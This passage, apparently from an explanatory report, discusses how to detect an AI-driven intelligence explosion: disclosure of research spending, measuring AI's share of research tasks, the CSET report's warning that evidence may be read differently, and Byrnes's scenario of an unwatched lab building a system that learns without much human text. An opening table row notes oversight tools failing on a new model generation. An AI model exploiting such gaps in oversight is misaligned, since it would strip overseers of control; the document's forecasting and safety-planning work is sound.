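| Oversight tools that worked on one generation fail on the next | The company's safety researchers | A modest change of architecture |

An outsider without access to the company's records would see few of these in time. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, because those figures are needed for better estimates of r, the returns to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. A rise in both would be a stronger sign of lasting acceleration than a rise in work per chip alone.

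Better data may not end the argument. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that people who disagree about how AI research works may interpret the same evidence differently, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. For example, a sceptic could take a sudden gain in efficiency as a sign that researchers are using up the last easy improvements, while Greenblatt might see the start of a rapid acceleration. Repeated measurements would help, because the sceptic expects the gains to shrink.

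The most important warning sign of Byrnes's scenario is a system that learns well without much human text. Such a system could come from a university or a small company that no regulator is watching. Byrnes wants alignment work and plans for safe testing to be ready before then, while the new method still looks unimportant.
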